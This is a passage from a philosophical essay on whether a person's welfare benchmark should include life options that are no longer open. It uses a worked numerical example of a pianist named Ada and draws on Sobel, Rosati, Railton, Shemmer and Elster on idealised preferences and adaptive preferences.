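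### What the numbers have to mean

The arithmetic above treats U as a quantity like weight, but Ada's preferences may not contain that much information. If they only rank lives, U is an ordinal scale, and we could replace 100, 75, 70, 60 and 30 with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Teaching would still be the best open life, but the shortfalls of 40 and 15 would become 3 and 2, and neither pair would measure how much better one life is than another.

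An order is therefore enough for advice if Ada knows what each choice will lead to. Estlund shows why it isn't enough if Ada doesn't know. If one reform would improve justice twice as much as another, a 50% chance of achieving it is as good as the certainty of achieving the other, but we can't tell from an order alone whether the improvement is twice as great. Suppose Ada might fail the teaching course and go on living as she does now. Teaching would be 15 points better than her present life and playing as an amateur 10 points better, so she should try to teach only if her chance of passing is above 10/15, or two in three. With the figures 5 to 1, the required chance would be above one in two.

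To measure shortfalls we need an interval scale, which captures how differences between lives compare. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) gives the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales as examples. To convert one interval scale into another, we multiply every number by the same positive amount and add a constant. If we double all of Ada's numbers, her shortfalls of 40 and 15 become 80 and 30, but one is still 2⅔ times the other. The figure 15 therefore means nothing until we fix a unit. If we instead add 100 to every number, the shortfalls don't change.

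Adding 100 to every score changes the percentages. Carrying on is now worth 160 and teaching 175, so carrying on scores about 91% of the best open life, up from 80%. Its score against the concert career rises from 60% to 160/200, or 80%. We can therefore move Ada from 60% to 80% either by excluding the concert career or by keeping it and shifting the zero of the scale. Saying that she has achieved 80% of her potential requires a ratio scale, which has a zero that isn't arbitrary. Estlund explains the difference with distances between cities, where we can ask how far Halifax is from Detroit but not simply how far Halifax is.

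Preferences over gambles are the usual source of interval information. Suppose a fully informed Ada is indifferent between carrying on for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of teaching and a one-third chance of the eight-hour practice life. Carrying on then lies two-thirds of the way up from 30 to 75, which is 60. We can work this out using only open lives, so excluding the concert career doesn't make the others harder to measure. But as Greaves and Lederman (2016) note in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Sen and the economist John Weymark have questioned whether the numbers we get from gambles measure differences in welfare. One worry is that Ada's answers may partly reflect how she feels about risk.

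To say that Ada's shortfall is larger than her sister's, we would also need a common unit for the two women, but each woman's preferences rank only her own possible lives. Greaves and Lederman regard this as an important objection to preference theories and argue that one popular reply to it fails.

### Where zero is

To make the percentages meaningful, we would have to say which life has zero welfare. Nebel lists several candidates, including never existing, a life that never gets better or worse, and the value that lives approach as they get shorter. He points out that calling one of these levels zero doesn't make it a real zero, just as calling the freezing point of water zero doesn't mean that ice has no temperature.

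Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, examines attempts to define a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. On one definition, a life is neutral if the good things in it balance the bad. Another definition starts from an empty life, such as one spent in a permanent coma, which contains nothing good or bad. Both work best for theories on which the value of a life is built up from its good and bad parts. Brown doubts that they suit theories on which one life is better than another because it is rational to prefer it as a whole. Accounts based on an ideal plan are theories of this second kind.

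Ada could instead consider whether she would rather live a given life or never have existed. This is at least a question about preferences. But Brown doesn't think a life can be better or worse for someone than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would be no life of hers to compare.

Another of Nebel's candidates is the worst life under consideration. We could then score Ada's present life by its position between the worst and best lives in the option set. Its score is (60 − 30)/(75 − 30), or about 67%, among the open lives, and 30/70, or about 43%, with the concert career included. These scores need only an interval scale because they are ratios of differences. But suppose arthritis makes eight hours of daily practice impossible and changes nothing else. Ada's present life is now the worst open life, and its score drops from 67% to 0% because she has lost an option she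 would never have taken.

Researchers who measure welfare with surveys have the same trouble locating zero. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) discusses where to put it on a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. If it is at 0, not even a life of constant agony can be bad, and if it is at 5, everyone who reports less than 5 has a bad life. In a pilot survey in the UK, the Institute got a figure of 1.26 when it asked people at what point life is no longer worth living, and 5.30 when it asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance. If Ada's present life scored 6 on that scale and the teaching life 7.5, her present life would be worth about 76% of the teaching life with the lower zero and 32% with the higher one. The shortfall would be 1.5 points with either, which is a good reason to report shortfalls rather than percentages.

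### Discarding closed lives before or after idealising

To find the best open life, we can ask a fully informed Ada to rank all five lives and then cross out the concert career, or we can cross it out first and ask her to rank the other four. With the values in the table, teaching comes first either way. The two methods are sure to agree only if Ada's ranking doesn't depend on which lives she is asked to rank, and if knowing about the closed lives doesn't change her tastes.

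The first condition is stronger than a standard requirement on rational choice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls property α. Under this requirement, someone who would choose an item from a set must also choose it from any subset that contains it. But we cross out the life Ada would choose from all five, so property α doesn't constrain her choice from the remaining four. She could rank teaching second when the concert career is available, choose amateur playing when it isn't, and still satisfy property α. To rule this out, we have to assume that a single ranking determines her choices from every set of options.

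Sen's best-known example of menu-dependent choice concerns a fruit basket at a dinner party. A guest politely takes nothing if the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. If the second apple is the closed option, the result depends on whether she ranks her options before or after we remove it. If she ranks them while both apples are there, an apple comes above nothing, and that order stays the same when we remove the other apple. If we remove it first, she chooses nothing. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't call such a pair of choices consistent or inconsistent without looking at something beyond the choices themselves, such as the person's aims or values.

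Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show that the guest can have a single ranking after all. She always prefers an apple to nothing, but good manners forbid her to take the last one, so she chooses the best of the items she is allowed to take. This ranking also seems right for her welfare, because the last apple would be as good for her as one of two apples.

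In another of Sen's examples, the menu carries information. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra offer reveals something about the host. A fully informed person would already know it, so this kind of menu dependence should disappear from idealised preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports a similar defence of property α, that it was only meant to apply to changes of menu that leave the person's information about the options the same. The entry questions whether one can identify those changes without already relying on something like property α. That doubt matters less here, since idealised preferences are fully informed by definition, but it could matter again if we told Ada only about her open lives.

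Sometimes, though, the other options seem to affect the value of a life itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes two equally undernourished people, one fasting and the other starving. The one who is fasting could eat, and Sen thinks we should take this into account when we assess how well each is doing.

Ada's view of teaching could depend on her other options in the same way. If she could still perform, teaching would be a vocation she had chosen over the stage. Since she can't, it might be painful to spend her days with gifted children who may get the career she gave up. Suppose teaching is worth 75 to her in the first situation and 65 in the second. If she ranks all five lives as though all were available, and we then remove the concert career, we will advise her to teach. If we remove it before she ranks them, she will choose amateur playing,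 at 70, which seems to be better advice.

We can make the two methods agree again by treating teaching while a concert career is still possible and teaching once it no longer is as different lives. At 50 Ada can no longer have the first, so we cross it out along with the concert career, and amateur playing ranks first under both methods. But we can't treat every change of menu as creating a different life, or no choice could count as menu-dependent and the first condition would be empty. It seems reasonable to separate two lives this way only if a fully informed Ada would care about the difference.

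### When knowledge changes tastes

The two methods can also give different results when the menu makes no difference to Ada's ranking. To rank the concert career, her idealised self has to know vividly what it would have been like. Suppose this knowledge makes other people's playing sound poor to her. Her score for teaching drops from 75 to 55 and her score for amateur playing from 70 to 50, so carrying on as now ranks highest among the lives still open to her. If she had never learned about the concert career, she would have chosen to teach.

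According to Greaves and Lederman, some theorists require idealised preferences to keep the person's actual fundamental values, while others let idealisation change them. Raibley doubts that full information and perfect deliberation would improve people's preferences in the way these theories intend. He also points out that idealising someone's preferences at 18, 50 or 85 may give different results, because people's tastes change with age. In Ada's table, we assume that her idealised preferences stay the same throughout.

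It would be a mistake to avoid the problem by keeping the idealised Ada ignorant of closed lives, since knowing about them may help her rank the open ones. Railton's ideal advisor offers a better solution. The advisor may find amateur music dull but would still want it for the actual Ada if she would enjoy it. So the idealised Ada should probably know about every life and rank the open ones by how well they would suit the actual Ada.

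### What the feasibility constraint changes

The restrictive answer places a feasibility constraint on the ideal, so that only open options may enter it. Both sides already accept this constraint for advice. They may still disagree about whether Ada should know about closed lives when she ranks the open ones, but that concerns her information, not what to recommend.

The constraint does not affect her level, since F does not appear in U(life). The example of the painful teaching job is not an exception. Losing the chance of a concert career changes what teaching would be like for her, and U reflects that just as it would reflect bad health, whether or not the option set includes the concert career.

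The constraint changes only the benchmark. Ada's shortfall is 15 with the constraint and 40 without it. If a person's welfare is their level, the two sides agree about how well off Ada is and disagree only about what to compare her life with. But if welfare is closeness to the benchmark, as in Raibley's reading of Rawls, the constraint changes how well her life is going and implies that her welfare rose on the day a concert career was no longer open to her.

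## Problems when closed options stay in the standard

If the concert career stays in the option set, Ada at 50 measures her life against one she can no longer lead. The comparison itself does no harm, but the unreachable life may distort other judgements. Ada might try to copy it. Her ideal advisor, knowing vividly what it would have been like, might despise the lives that are left or be unable to compare them fairly. Or the advisor might recommend what would suit a concert pianist. Philosophers have raised versions of all these worries about idealised preferences, though most have less to do with closed options than they seem to.

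### Copying the unreachable life

People who can't have the best life may settle for the available life that most resembles it. Ada can't have the concert career, but she can still choose a life of practising eight hours a day as concert pianists do, even though that is the worst life open to her.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result about such cases in 1956. They studied the conditions an economy must meet to work as well as possible, such as that prices equal the cost of producing one more unit. They showed that if one of these conditions can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer best, even where that is still possible. Economists call this the theory of the second best.

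Suppose Ada has ten free hours a day to divide between practice and friends, and an hour with friends is worth 3 points. While she has concerts to prepare for, each of the first eight hours of practice is worth 10 points, and any more is worth nothing because her hands are tired. Her best day is then eight hours of practice and two with friends, which gives 80 + 6 = 86 points. Now suppose the concerts are gone and, as a result, an hour of practice is worth only 1 point. She can still divide her day the same way, but that now gives 8 + 6 = 14 points, whereas ten hours with friends would give 30.

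The best division changes because the value of practice depends on whether she has concerts. Schwarz explains the general condition in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. Goods are separable, roughly, if the value of one doesn't depend on how much the person has of the others. The ideal balance among the remaining goods is sure to stay right only if the goods are separable and so are the limits on combining them. Otherwise, someone who can't get the ideal balance between two goods should not aim for the ideal balance between any of the goods.

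All of this applies outside economics too. Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends the theorem to the choice of abstract principles about how things ought to be, but argues that its implications are more specific than people usually assume. As Schwarz points out, the theorem concerns the balance between goods, so the best achievable life may still share some features with the ideal one. Ada's best life at 20 and her best life at 50 might both include an hour's walk every day.

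Schwarz also thinks getting as close as possible to the ideal may be the right policy, provided we measure closeness in things that are good in themselves. Such goods are plausibly separable, so the value of a life is the sum of the values of the goods in it. Even then, getting as close as possible to the ideal amount of a good can be a mistake. If the ideal amount is 7 and only amounts below 6 are available, the best available amount may be 2. For example, a half-trained ear might spoil Ada's pleasure in amateur music without making her play any better. But Schwarz suggests that if more of a good is always better than less, the closest achievable life is also the best one.

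This doesn't work well when the ideal is a life that someone could really have led. Such a life involves compromises, so a worse life may contain more of some goods. Suppose the values of Ada's lives come from three goods, as follows:

| Life | Mastery of the piano | Sharing music | Friends and family | Total | Sum of the differences from the concert life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert pianist | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | 0 |
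| Piano teacher | 20 | 30 | 25 | 75 | 55 |
| Amateur player | 30 | 22 | 18 | 70 | 36 |
| Practising eight hours a day | 25 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 70 |

The amateur's life is closer to the concert pianist's than the teacher's life is, but the teacher's life is better. Two of the differences between teaching and the concert career are improvements, but a measure of resemblance counts them as departures from the ideal. If we subtract the improvements instead of adding them, teaching is 40 − 5 − 10 = 25 points away, which is its shortfall in value. So closeness agrees with value only if it no longer measures resemblance. It is also doubtful whether the value of a whole life is a sum of this kind. Ada might rank the concert career first because of how its parts fit together.

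Raibley (2012), in *Welfare over Time and the Case for Holism*, objects to Rawls on the same grounds, since several very good lives may all differ markedly from the ideal one. The paper also rejects the assumption that each person has a single ideal plan. Suppose that at 20 Ada could have become a surgeon, and that this life would have been exactly as good for her as the concert career. At 50, teaching the piano resembles one of these ideals and working in a clinic resembles the other. A measure of resemblance therefore gives different results depending on which ideal we use, but the shortfall of teaching is 25 with either. Raibley's own theory still compares lives with a paradigm, but does not assume a single ideal plan.

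Leaving out closed options would only partly solve the problem. If teaching is the benchmark, Ada can copy the ideal by teaching, and no harm comes of it. But resemblance to the benchmark is still a bad measure of the lives below it. If she enrolled on the teaching course and dropped out in the first winter, her life would look more like the teaching life than her present one does, but it would be a worse life. The objection therefore applies to using any ideal as a template and to advice to imitate one that is out of reach, but not to subtracting the value of Ada's life from 100.

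### Looking down from a better life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining welfare by what people would prefer if they were fully informed is unworkable. One objection is that a person's informed selves at different ages may disagree. Listening to only one of them seems arbitrary, but listening to them all requires some way to settle their disagreements. Shemmer adds that even a single informed self may change its mind, because every new moment of life provides more information.

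Two more of Sobel's objections concern how the advisor learns what the lives are like. Sobel thinks we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can spoil our experience of another. The advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life alongside many others is very different from living it, so the advisor may no longer be able to judge it properly. The process might also drive the advisor mad.

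Sobel's remaining objection is that an advisor who has known something close to perfection might think the actual person better off dead. We might see our own future in a similar way if an accident were about to leave us with severe brain damage. That future might be worth living in itself, yet seem unbearable compared with the life we have now. Death is sometimes better for a person, but the advisor might reach that conclusion about a perfectly decent life just because other lives are so much better.

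Suppose the concert career scores 100, teaching 75 and carrying on as now 60, and the advisor treats the concert career as normal and feels every point below it as a loss of two. Teaching then feels like −50 and carrying on like −80. If the advisor treated Ada's present life as normal instead, carrying on would be 0 and teaching +15. Teaching ranks higher both times. The advisor's high standards put all of Ada's open lives below zero but don't change their order, so the advice stays the same unless death is among the options. We can no longer trust the judgement that a life is or isn't worth living, but that judgement is hard to make anyway because nobody has found an uncontroversial zero for welfare.

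In a more extreme version, the advisor might find all of Ada's remaining lives so dreary that they seemed equally bad, as a gourmet might not bother to tell two canteen lunches apart. That would also damage the ranking, leaving Ada with no useful advice.

A smaller option set would reduce the advisor's bias a little. If the advisor knew only the lives open to Ada at 50, the best would be worth 75, and her present life would look less dismal by comparison. But at 20 Ada still has the concert career open to her, so under the restrictive answer her advisor's standards would be as high as before. A 20-year-old in a miserable situation, with wonderful lives still possible, has the most to lose from an advisor with this bias.

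The advisor also looks down on Ada for a reason unrelated to the option set. Railton's advisor has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, which no possible life of Ada's would have given her. Sobel's comparison with brain damage concerns the loss of mental powers, so it applies even if Ada has only one life open to her. The advisor might be horrified at the thought of being as slow and forgetful as Ada, even if Ada could never have played in a concert hall.

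It isn't obvious that a preference theorist is entitled to ignore the advisor's verdict when it results from contrast. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealising someone's desires to fitting a watch with a new battery. We replace the battery because we want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to fix it. Similarly, if the advisor's wishes are what make things good for Ada, it is hard to see what could be wrong with them, unless we already have some other idea of what is good for her.

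Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers Enoch with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, try the flavours in different orders, and be equally hungry each time. These precautions give the taster a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour is like, and we can take them without knowing which flavour ought to win. This reasoning also seems to answer the worry that Sobel raised in 1994. If the advisor finds Ada's present life worthless only because it comes straight after the concert career, then the order has distorted the advisor's impression of that life, as an uncleansed palate distorts a taste. We can set the verdict aside for that reason, without first deciding how good the life is.

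Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, is more dismissive, holding that we imagine an ideal judge might go mad or despise us only because we treat the judge too much like a human being. This is a good reply if the judge is just a procedure for ranking lives, but it is less convincing if the judge has to be a version of Ada, since some of her human reactions must then remain. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel says that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Even if an advisor without any of Ada's limitations did not despise her life, that advisor might not care about music.

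### One mind and many lives

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that any advisor could fully appreciate all of a person's possible lives. Norlin explains the difficulty by contrasting a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach has the same tastes afterwards, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normally, people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change personality so completely between them that no settled character would be left to prefer either.

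Ada's lives also differ in this way, though less dramatically. As a concert pianist she would find wrong notes painful, and as a teacher she would need to enjoy a child's first clumsy tune. Shemmer thinks this sort of argument succeeds against the usual theories because they require the advisor to take conflicting points of view at the same time.

Norlin is less convinced, and says Rosati shows only that it is very puzzling to imagine such an advisor. Norlin also suggests that we could require the advisor to know everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Rosati might accept a theory of that kind.

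Other replies, which Gwern summarises, still require full information but make it easier to have. Gerald Beaulieu argues that an advisor with a good enough memory could appreciate very different viewpoints. Anton Tupa thinks the advisor can judge a life from facts about it without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Tupa seems to underestimate what the advisor needs to find out, since Ada could know every fact about stage fright and still be surprised by how much she minds it. Beaulieu's proposal is more promising, because people do compare experiences they can't have at the same time. Most people know whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry, even though nobody can taste one while paying full attention to the taste of the other.

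Gwern's own reply is to drop the demand that the advisor never make a mistake. Gwern argues that one can invent a case where any given moral theory goes wrong, so an argument that depends on this demand would rule out every theory. This seems right if the advisor is only a way of finding out what is good for Ada. But if the advisor's preferences determine what is good for her, we can't dismiss a bad verdict as an error, because we have no other standard to correct it by.

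A reader called torekp, commenting on Gwern's summary, suggests that we accept some gaps in the ranking. If some well-informed versions of Ada would recommend one life and others another, perhaps neither life is better for her, and they aren't equally good either. A theory of welfare is no worse for leaving such cases open, just as a definition of baldness shouldn't give a definite answer about every head.

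Excluding closed options makes the advisor's task much smaller. Ada's tree of choices had 32 complete lives open to her at 20 and four at 50. To compare every pair, the advisor would need (32 × 31)/2 = 496 comparisons at 20 and (4 × 3)/2 = 6 at 50. The four lives left at 50 also share the thirty years since she was 20, so they are likely to require much the same sensibilities.

But Rosati's difficulty doesn't depend on the number of lives. It arises even for the advisor of a man with only two lives open to him, one sympathetic and one obtuse. The restrictive answer doesn't help at all when Ada is 20, because none of the 32 lives has closed. Even when she is 50, her advisor can't entirely ignore the concert career, since her regret at giving up the stage affects what teaching would be like for her.

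Gaps in the ranking cause more problems for the benchmark than for the advice. Suppose no single point of view takes in both the concert career and Ada's life at 50. Then the difference between them has no definite value, so we can't say that her shortfall is 40, and at best we might say that it lies in some wide range. The advisor can still compare teaching with carrying on as now, because Ada could lead either life without becoming a very different person. So she may get good advice about her future even if nobody can say how far her life has fallen short of the best one. This gives the restrictive answer an advantage, at least when the lives still open to a person are fairly similar.

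### Advice for someone else

Suppose Ada doesn't know when applications for the teaching course close. It would be good for her to find out. But a fully informed Ada would already know the date, so she wouldn't want to find out. If what is good for Ada is whatever she would want with full information, then finding out the date isn't good for her, which is absurd.

Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It occurs when someone explains how things are by what would happen under certain conditions, and overlooks that those conditions would change what they are explaining. Ada needs to find out the date because she lacks information, but the theory relies on what she would want if she had that information.

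The same thing can happen with tastes, as in Griffin's caviar example. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and is eager to prove difficult theorems. That eagerness has little to do with what would be good for the labourer.

Railton's ideal advisor solves this problem, because an informed Ada would want the actual Ada to look up the closing date. The concert career doesn't need this solution when it is used as a benchmark, because its value of 100 is the value of a whole life in which Ada trains for decades and develops the tastes to enjoy her career. Using that value as a benchmark doesn't mean recommending the career to Ada if she lacks those tastes.

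Shemmer objects that Railton doesn't say how the advisor should get from her own wants to advice for the actual person. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, this shows what John wants but little about what is good for the neighbour. An advisor's wants for the actual person might likewise show little about what is good for that person. If an informed self wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, we would think he had a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer, not that hard work was good for his actual self.

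Railton's theory seems to rely on people having some goodwill towards their actual selves. Shemmer argues that we can't simply add that the advisor is benevolent, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting to promote their welfare, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Shemmer thinks it would also be circular to tell the advisor to want for Ada whatever she wants for herself, except for things Ada wouldn't enjoy, since a desire theory is partly meant to explain pleasure and welfare in terms of what people want.

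Shemmer then looks for a reading of Railton's formula that supplies a rule. Suppose I dislike bitter lemonade and am about to drink a glass of it, thinking it is gin. My informed self would want me not to want it, but can't change the fact that I wanted it a moment ago. So on the most literal reading, my informed self wants my desire to vanish suddenly, for no reason I could understand. Shemmer thinks it would usually be unreasonable to wish this on anyone.

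If we instead ask what my informed self would want me to want if I knew everything too, the problem of the labourer and the theorems returns, because I would then be just like my informed self. We could explain the change in my desires by supposing that I learn what my informed self wants for me, but we still wouldn't know what my informed self should recommend.

On the only reading that Shemmer thinks coherent, my informed self may want something for me only if it would be rational for me to start wanting it when I learned of the advice. There must be a justification that I could accept, or at least one that someone I have good reason to trust could understand. Advice not to drink from a glass that contains petrol passes this test, because I want to stay alive and someone could show me evidence of what is in the glass. But suppose I have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and my informed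 self has discovered that vanilla is wonderful. Shemmer argues that my informed self's delight gives me no reason to want vanilla unless vanilla serves some aim I already have or ought to have.

This rule has consequences that are hard to believe. In one of Shemmer's examples, a man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest Bond film. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a good drama, and most of us would say his life would have gone better if he had seen one. But nothing he could have learned beforehand would have justified changing his mind, since he wanted a good action film and got one. On Shemmer's reading of Railton, then, wanting to see a drama wasn't part of his good. Shemmer concludes we have to give up either the theory or our intuitions about such cases.

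Part of the difficulty comes from using one formula both to give advice and to compare outcomes afterwards. By the time the man leaves the cinema, spending that evening at the drama is a closed option. When we say it would have been better, we are comparing the evening he had with one he could have had, not recommending anything. It makes sense to require that a person could accept advice before acting on it, but there is no obvious reason to require this of a comparison made afterwards. Railton can't easily give this reply, because his theory defines a person's good by what the advisor would want the person to want. But someone who uses idealised preferences to rank lives directly can say that the evening at the drama ranks higher, even if nobody could have justified the choice to the man in advance.

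We may also doubt Shemmer's charge of circularity, which depends on explaining pleasure by what people want or would want. If pleasure is a kind of feeling that we can recognise without a theory of welfare, wanting to enjoy oneself is an ordinary aim, and vanilla ice cream may be a means to it. The advisor could then recommend vanilla because I would like it. Preference theorists who reply this way can keep their theory, though in a less ambitious form.

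Rosati has a related worry that people may not care what their informed selves want for them. In Norlin's account of the argument, a woman bluntly points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has to empathise with the friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, and so wants her to be more tactful. The woman herself lacks this empathy, and may feel no more bound by this wish than someone who hates chocolate would by the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be. If the woman would like to be a good friend, she has a reason of her own to listen to her informed self.

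Leaving out closed options gives the advisor only a small part of the rule that Shemmer asks for. It keeps the advisor from recommending what Ada can no longer do, but the advisor also needs guidance about options that are still open. The vanilla ice cream was open to the person who had never tried it, and so was the drama before the man bought his ticket. Ada, at 50, can still play chamber music with other amateurs, but she prefers television. If she would like more company in the evenings, the advisor can point out that the local players are friendly and meet every Tuesday. If she wouldn't, the advisor can offer only the fact that a better-informed Ada loves chamber music, and it is still unclear what that fact should mean to Ada as she is now.

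## Problems when only open options count

Leaving closed options out of the benchmark spares Ada a comparison with a life she can't lead. But it also means the benchmark falls each time she loses her best remaining option.

Suppose a colleague wants Ada to stay at the office. He tells the teaching college, and later the local chamber music society, that she stole from a former employer, and each resolves to turn her down if she ever applies. She hasn't applied yet, so she hears nothing about it and her days go on as before. If her lives have the same values as in the earlier table, the lies have these effects:

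| | Best open life | Shortfall if she carries on | Carrying on as a share of the best open life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lies | Teaching, 75 | 15 | 80% |
| After the college believes them | Amateur playing, 70 | 10 | 86% |
| After the society believes them too | Carrying on, 60 | 0 | 100% |

Ada has risen from 80% to 100% of the best life still open to her, although nothing in her life has improved. If closed options also count, the benchmark is still the concert career and her shortfall is 40 in every row.

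Her life could even get worse while her score went up. Suppose the lies also reach her employer, who cuts her pay, so that carrying on is now worth 50. It is still the best life open to her, so her shortfall remains zero. Since the lies began, the best open life has lost 25 points and her own life has lost 10, so the original gap of 15 has disappeared. A person's shortfall shrinks whenever a misfortune takes more from their best alternative than from the life they are leading.

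Anyone who equates welfare with closeness to this benchmark has to accept that the colleague did Ada a favour. They must also assign the highest possible welfare to some people who have very little. A prisoner whose guards decide how he spends every hour has only one life open to him, so he is leading the best one he can, however bad it is. A government that wanted its citizens to come closer to their best open lives could either improve their lives or remove the better alternatives, and removing them would often be cheaper. A court that tried to compensate Ada for her shortfall would also have nothing to pay, because the lies that gave her a claim removed the shortfall.

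### What would have happened otherwise

Defenders of the restrictive answer can reply that the benchmark was not meant to measure welfare or harm. Welfare is how well a person's life is going, and the prisoner's level may be 10. His zero shortfall means only that he can't raise that level himself, which strengthens the case for someone else to help him.

On the counterfactual account of harm, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it, and the size of the harm is how much better off she would have been. Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, discusses a formula that Fred Feldman proposed for measuring this. On this formula, an event's value for a person is the value of her life if it happens minus the value of her life if it doesn't. Feldman imagines dying on a flight to Europe. If his life is worth 500 when it ends there and 1,100 when he lives to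 enjoy his retirement, his death has a value of −600 for him.

The court can calculate Ada's loss without considering the concert career. Suppose she would have enrolled in September, finished the course and become a teacher. The colleague's lies then have a value of 60 − 75 = −15 for her, so the court knows how much to compensate her. If she had only a 60% chance of finishing, and would otherwise have carried on as she is now, her expected loss is 0.6 × 15 = 9.

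This is a good reply, but it depends on a closed option. By the time the court sits, the teaching life is as unavailable to Ada as the concert career. The restrictive answer can still exclude it from her ideal plan, but the account of harm has to include it. The account also uses only one closed life, the one she would have led, which may be far from the best she could have led. Suppose the talented woman whom a new government barred from the conservatories would soon have tired of the piano and opened a shop. If that life is worth 65 to her and her present life is worth 60, the ban left her 5 points worse off, even though it closed off a life worth 100.

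If Ada would never have applied to the college or the music society, then on this account the colleague's lies did her no harm. Perhaps we should accept this and say that he wronged her without harming her. The account's results are harder to accept when a second cause would have produced the same loss. Suppose that the government barred the woman in March and that, if it hadn't, the director of her conservatory would have expelled her in April. She would have lost her career without the ban too, so the ban did her almost no harm. The director did nothing, so he didn't harm her either. On this account, apparently nobody is responsible for her loss of a career worth 100.

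The obvious remedy is to ask how her life would have gone without either obstacle, but then we need to know which obstacles to imagine away. She might also have been short of money, or inclined to give up. The more obstacles we remove, the closer the comparison comes to the best life she could have led, which is the unrestricted benchmark that the counterfactual account was supposed to replace.

The formula also requires the same person to exist in both lives. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan argues that, in most cases, a person born with a severe cognitive impairment would never have existed without the act that led to it, and someone else would have been born instead. In those cases, the person has no better alternative life to subtract from.

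Even when we know what would have happened, we still need to know how much each life is worth to the person. If losing an option changes what she wants, it can also change how much each life is worth to her.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster builds an argument on this in "Sour grapes", a chapter in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). If all that matters is getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by being kept away from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so it seems wrong to use his preferences to justify keeping them from him.

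An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes because the alternatives are out of reach. Elster attributes this to an unconscious drive that changes the want to relieve the tension of wanting what one can't have. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people notice that they are frustrated, understand why, and set out to change their wants. Stoics and Buddhists recommend something like this, and so in effect does Sidgwick when he describes the prudent man who tries to stop wanting fine weather.

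Elster imagines someone who doesn't get a promotion. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, because he has misjudged the facts. He may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is an adaptive preference. Or he may rearrange his life to make the most of the leisure a humbler job allows, which is character planning. Elster thinks character planning usually leads people to value what they have more highly, while adaptation usually makes them think less of what they have lost. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so people end up wanting less than they could get.

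Ada's shortfall can shrink either because she values teaching more or because she values the concert career less. Suppose she learns to love teaching, and its value to her rises from 75 to 85. Her shortfall as a teacher then drops from 25 to 15 because her life has got better. If she instead persuades herself that concert life is shallow, and its value to her drops from 100 to 90, the shortfall also drops to 15, but her life is no better than it was.

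Counting closed options therefore can't protect us from adaptive preferences by itself. If Ada's contempt for the stage were deep enough to bring the concert career down to 50, teaching would be the benchmark even with the concert career in the option set. Idealisation would first have to undo the adaptation. Full information should correct wishful thinking, and it would correct the fox's preference if he were wrong about how the grapes taste. It may not help a fox who knew exactly how sweet they were and had stopped liking sweet things.

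One can't tell whether a preference is adaptive from the preference alone, so Elster looks for signs in how it came about and how it changes. One sign is whether the change is reversible. Suppose a farm labourer who was reluctant to leave the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, sending him back to the farm shouldn't make him forget. If he has merely got used to the city, he will probably get used to the farm again. This sign isn't conclusive, because an addiction can be irreversible too.

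Elster also suggests, tentatively, that a person's preferences are autonomous only if no two options swap places in their ranking when the set of available options changes. A preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a preference, but a reversal is suspicious. One of Elster's examples is someone who, as a free civilian, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside comes to prefer being a guard even to being free.

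This test would also flag some reasonable people. If teaching becomes painful for Ada once she can no longer perform, it may drop below amateur playing in her ranking. The order reverses only because teaching would be different for her. A reversal is a reason to look for the cause, which sometimes involves no mistake.

The absence of choice is weaker evidence still. Someone with few options is more likely to have adapted to them, and Elster takes wanting many things one can't have as a sign of independence. If Ada still longs for the stage at 50, we have some reason to trust her when she says she likes her job.

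### Is it bad to adapt?

Much of what people want is shaped by what has been within reach. Ada likes the food she grew up with and the language she happens to speak, and nobody thinks she should distrust these tastes. People also have good reasons to want what they can get, since doing so saves them effort and disappointment. Defenders of adaptive preferences conclude that many such preferences are rational. On one version of this view, whether a preference is rational depends on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. If Ada knows that she took to teaching only because she couldn't perform, and is glad that she did, the origin of her preference is no objection to it.

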